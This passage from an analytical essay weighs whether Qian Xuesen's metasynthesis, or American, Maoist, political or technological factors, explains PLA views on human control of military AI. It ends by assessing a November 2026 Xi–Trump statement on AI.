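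On this test, Xie, Feng and Geng make working use of Qian's ideas because they propose a version of his hall. So does Cao Longbing, whose software is built around the division between human and machine intelligence. But they all chose to write about metasynthesis, so they could hardly have left Qian out. Their work is evidence that a small group of specialists still develops the idea, but it is weak evidence about officers who write on command in general.

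Counting citations would also miss some influence, because people stop naming the source of an idea once it becomes ordinary. An officer who books time in a combat laboratory has no reason to mention Qian. Qian might therefore have influenced Hu more than Hu's published references suggest. A design document in which Hu's team considered a fully automatic simulation and rejected it for Qian's reasons would settle the matter, but no such document is public.

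### How Chinese is the tradition?

Most of the parts of Qian's approach came from abroad. Palladium describes his work with von Kármán on *Toward New Horizons*, a classified report for the US Army Air Forces on what air warfare might look like decades later. Qian also sat on the Air Force's scientific advisory board, so he had seen scientists pool their judgement for generals long before he proposed a seminar hall for China's leaders. He came to cybernetics through the problem of missile guidance.

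Qian was open about where operations research came from. According to P2P Foundation's *Chinese Cybernetics*, he believed that the war had let the United States advance rapidly in military logistics by using mathematics. The mathematician Hua Luogeng, who set up another operations research group in 1958, had attended Norbert Wiener's lectures at Tsinghua University in Beijing in the 1930s. Wiener published *Cybernetics* more than ten years later, so the lectures connect Hua to him personally but don't show that Hua learned the theory there.

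The state planning that gave these scientists their opportunity had a Soviet origin. *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War* (Wang, 2016) traces China's twelve-year science plan to a January 1955 report by V. A. Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist who advised the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Qian was then still under surveillance in California. After his return, he helped write missiles, computers and automation into the plan, which the government completed in late 1956.

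Qian and his colleagues combined existing elements in a new way. They took the overall design department from the missile programme, the models from control theory and operations research, and the terms for two kinds of wisdom from Xiong Shili. Yu Jingyuan, Qian's co-author in 1990, also named the Marxist theory of knowledge and practice as the method's philosophical basis. No American institution had proposed quite this procedure for governing a country. It is reasonable to call metasynthesis Chinese in that sense, even though Qian trained in Pasadena and some of the method's components came from abroad.

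This history makes the rival explanations harder to separate. Qian's method draws partly on Mao's theory of practice, so a PLA author who insists on testing plans against experience may be following either man. Comparing Qian's influence with American influence partly means comparing American ideas of the 1940s with those of the 2010s. Wang Feiyue belongs on both sides of the comparison because he earned his doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State before joining Dai's institute.

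Officers also have a political reason to stress Chinese sources, because a Pentagon idea they want to adopt may be easier to recommend as a development of Qian's work. In such a case, the link to Qian helps explain how the idea won approval, but the idea itself came from the Pentagon.

### What outside analysts conclude

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, wrote one of the first long studies of its plans for AI, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The title comes from a Chinese idea that combat may one day become too fast for human minds to follow. Kania found that PLA strategists were paying close attention to AlphaGo and to American programmes, including the Third Offset. She also thought that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to remove people from some decisions, partly to make up for weaknesses in its own personnel. Her argument combines borrowing from the United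 States, new technology and doubts about Chinese personnel, and does not depend on Qian's influence.

Researchers at two American organisations also explain PLA views without relying on Qian. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study of Chinese writing on AI by Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of CNA, which does much of its work for the US Navy, treats the PLA's ideas chiefly as a response to technological change and military competition. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not understand or trust. Those worries are good evidence for the technological explanation, because they concern faults that engineers might one day fix.

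Another CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined 343 AI-related purchasing contracts that the PLA awarded in 2020. Contracts are excellent evidence of what an army buys, but they don't record where the ideas behind the purchases came from, so this kind of research could not detect Qian's influence even if it were strong.

The analysts who give Qian a large role mostly write about the civilian state. Greenhalgh describes his circle's role in population policy. Samantha Hoffman, who studies Chinese state security, connects his systems thinking with the Party's methods of managing society. Palladium concludes that the cyberneticists' most lasting effect on day-to-day government was in policing, through what Qian called "legal systems engineering".

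The policing example is fairly weak evidence of Qian's influence. During the 1983 "Strike Hard" campaign against crime, a beat officer in Beijing could report the names of suspects and their possible accomplices to the station, which passed them up the chain and received information in return. Police forces did this long before systems engineering. Chinese specialists in legal systems engineering acknowledge their debt to Qian, which is better evidence, though such acknowledgements can be ceremonial too.

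Palladium questions how far scientists' ideas governed what officials did. During the Great Leap Forward, Maoist political discipline shaped how officials carried out proposals more than scientific advice did. Under the one-child policy, families hid births from the registers, so the planners' figures were wrong. Local officials often paid more attention to which faction was winning in Beijing than to any model.

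Likewise, an army brigade that fears punishment may report 90 per cent of its vehicles ready when only 60 per cent are, and a planning system will then assign it a task it can't perform. Qian's procedure depends on people being willing to correct the model, but Party discipline can oblige them to endorse the result instead, without any change to the slogan about people being in the lead.

These analysts also tend to find the causes they set out to study. A historian who starts with Qian and works forward will keep finding his students, while a military analyst who starts with last year's articles and looks for their sources will mostly find recent American programmes. To find out which causes mattered, someone would have to follow a single PLA command system from its first design papers to its use by a real staff, and secrecy makes that very difficult.

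### The statement of November 2026

In November 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's account of the talks called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control". This sounds like Qian's principle. But every explanation in the table predicts it:

- **Qian** wanted people to lead any system that combined them with computers.
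- **Mao** taught that people, not things, are decisive.
- **The Party** would hardly announce that it might lose control of its own weapons.
- **American policy** had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons since 2012, and in November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **Unreliable technology** gives every government a reason to promise control.

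China's statement is weak evidence that metasynthesis made a real difference to PLA views of command. Suppose an observer starts out 30 per cent confident that it did, and thinks China had a 95 per cent chance of making the statement if metasynthesis made a difference and a 90 per cent chance if it did not. The statement should then raise the observer's confidence to about 31 per cent.

A PLA manual that required experts to challenge a model, and its builders to revise it, would be much more informative than the statement. If such a manual had a 30 per cent chance of appearing with Qian's influence and a 5 per cent chance without it, finding one would raise the probability that he had influence from 30 per cent to 72 per cent. Searching the relevant manuals and finding no such requirement would lower it to 24 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the statement would be weak evidence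 under any similar ones.

The wording, if it is evidence of anything, suggests a source other than Qian. "Human control" describes a restraint on AI rather than the partnership in his slogan. Chinese officials had already used the phrase for AI in general. Calls for AI to remain under human control appeared in a government committee's ethical norms of September 2021 and in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. The simplest explanation is that Chinese diplomats repeated a standard phrase.

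The word "always" is slight evidence at best against the technological explanation, which predicts human control only until machines become good enough. Governments seldom set a time limit when they offer a reassurance.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specifically military account of the talks, saying, according to Voice of America, that the leaders had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released afterwards included this. Even if one had, "involved" could describe both an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds and a panel that spends a month correcting the model.
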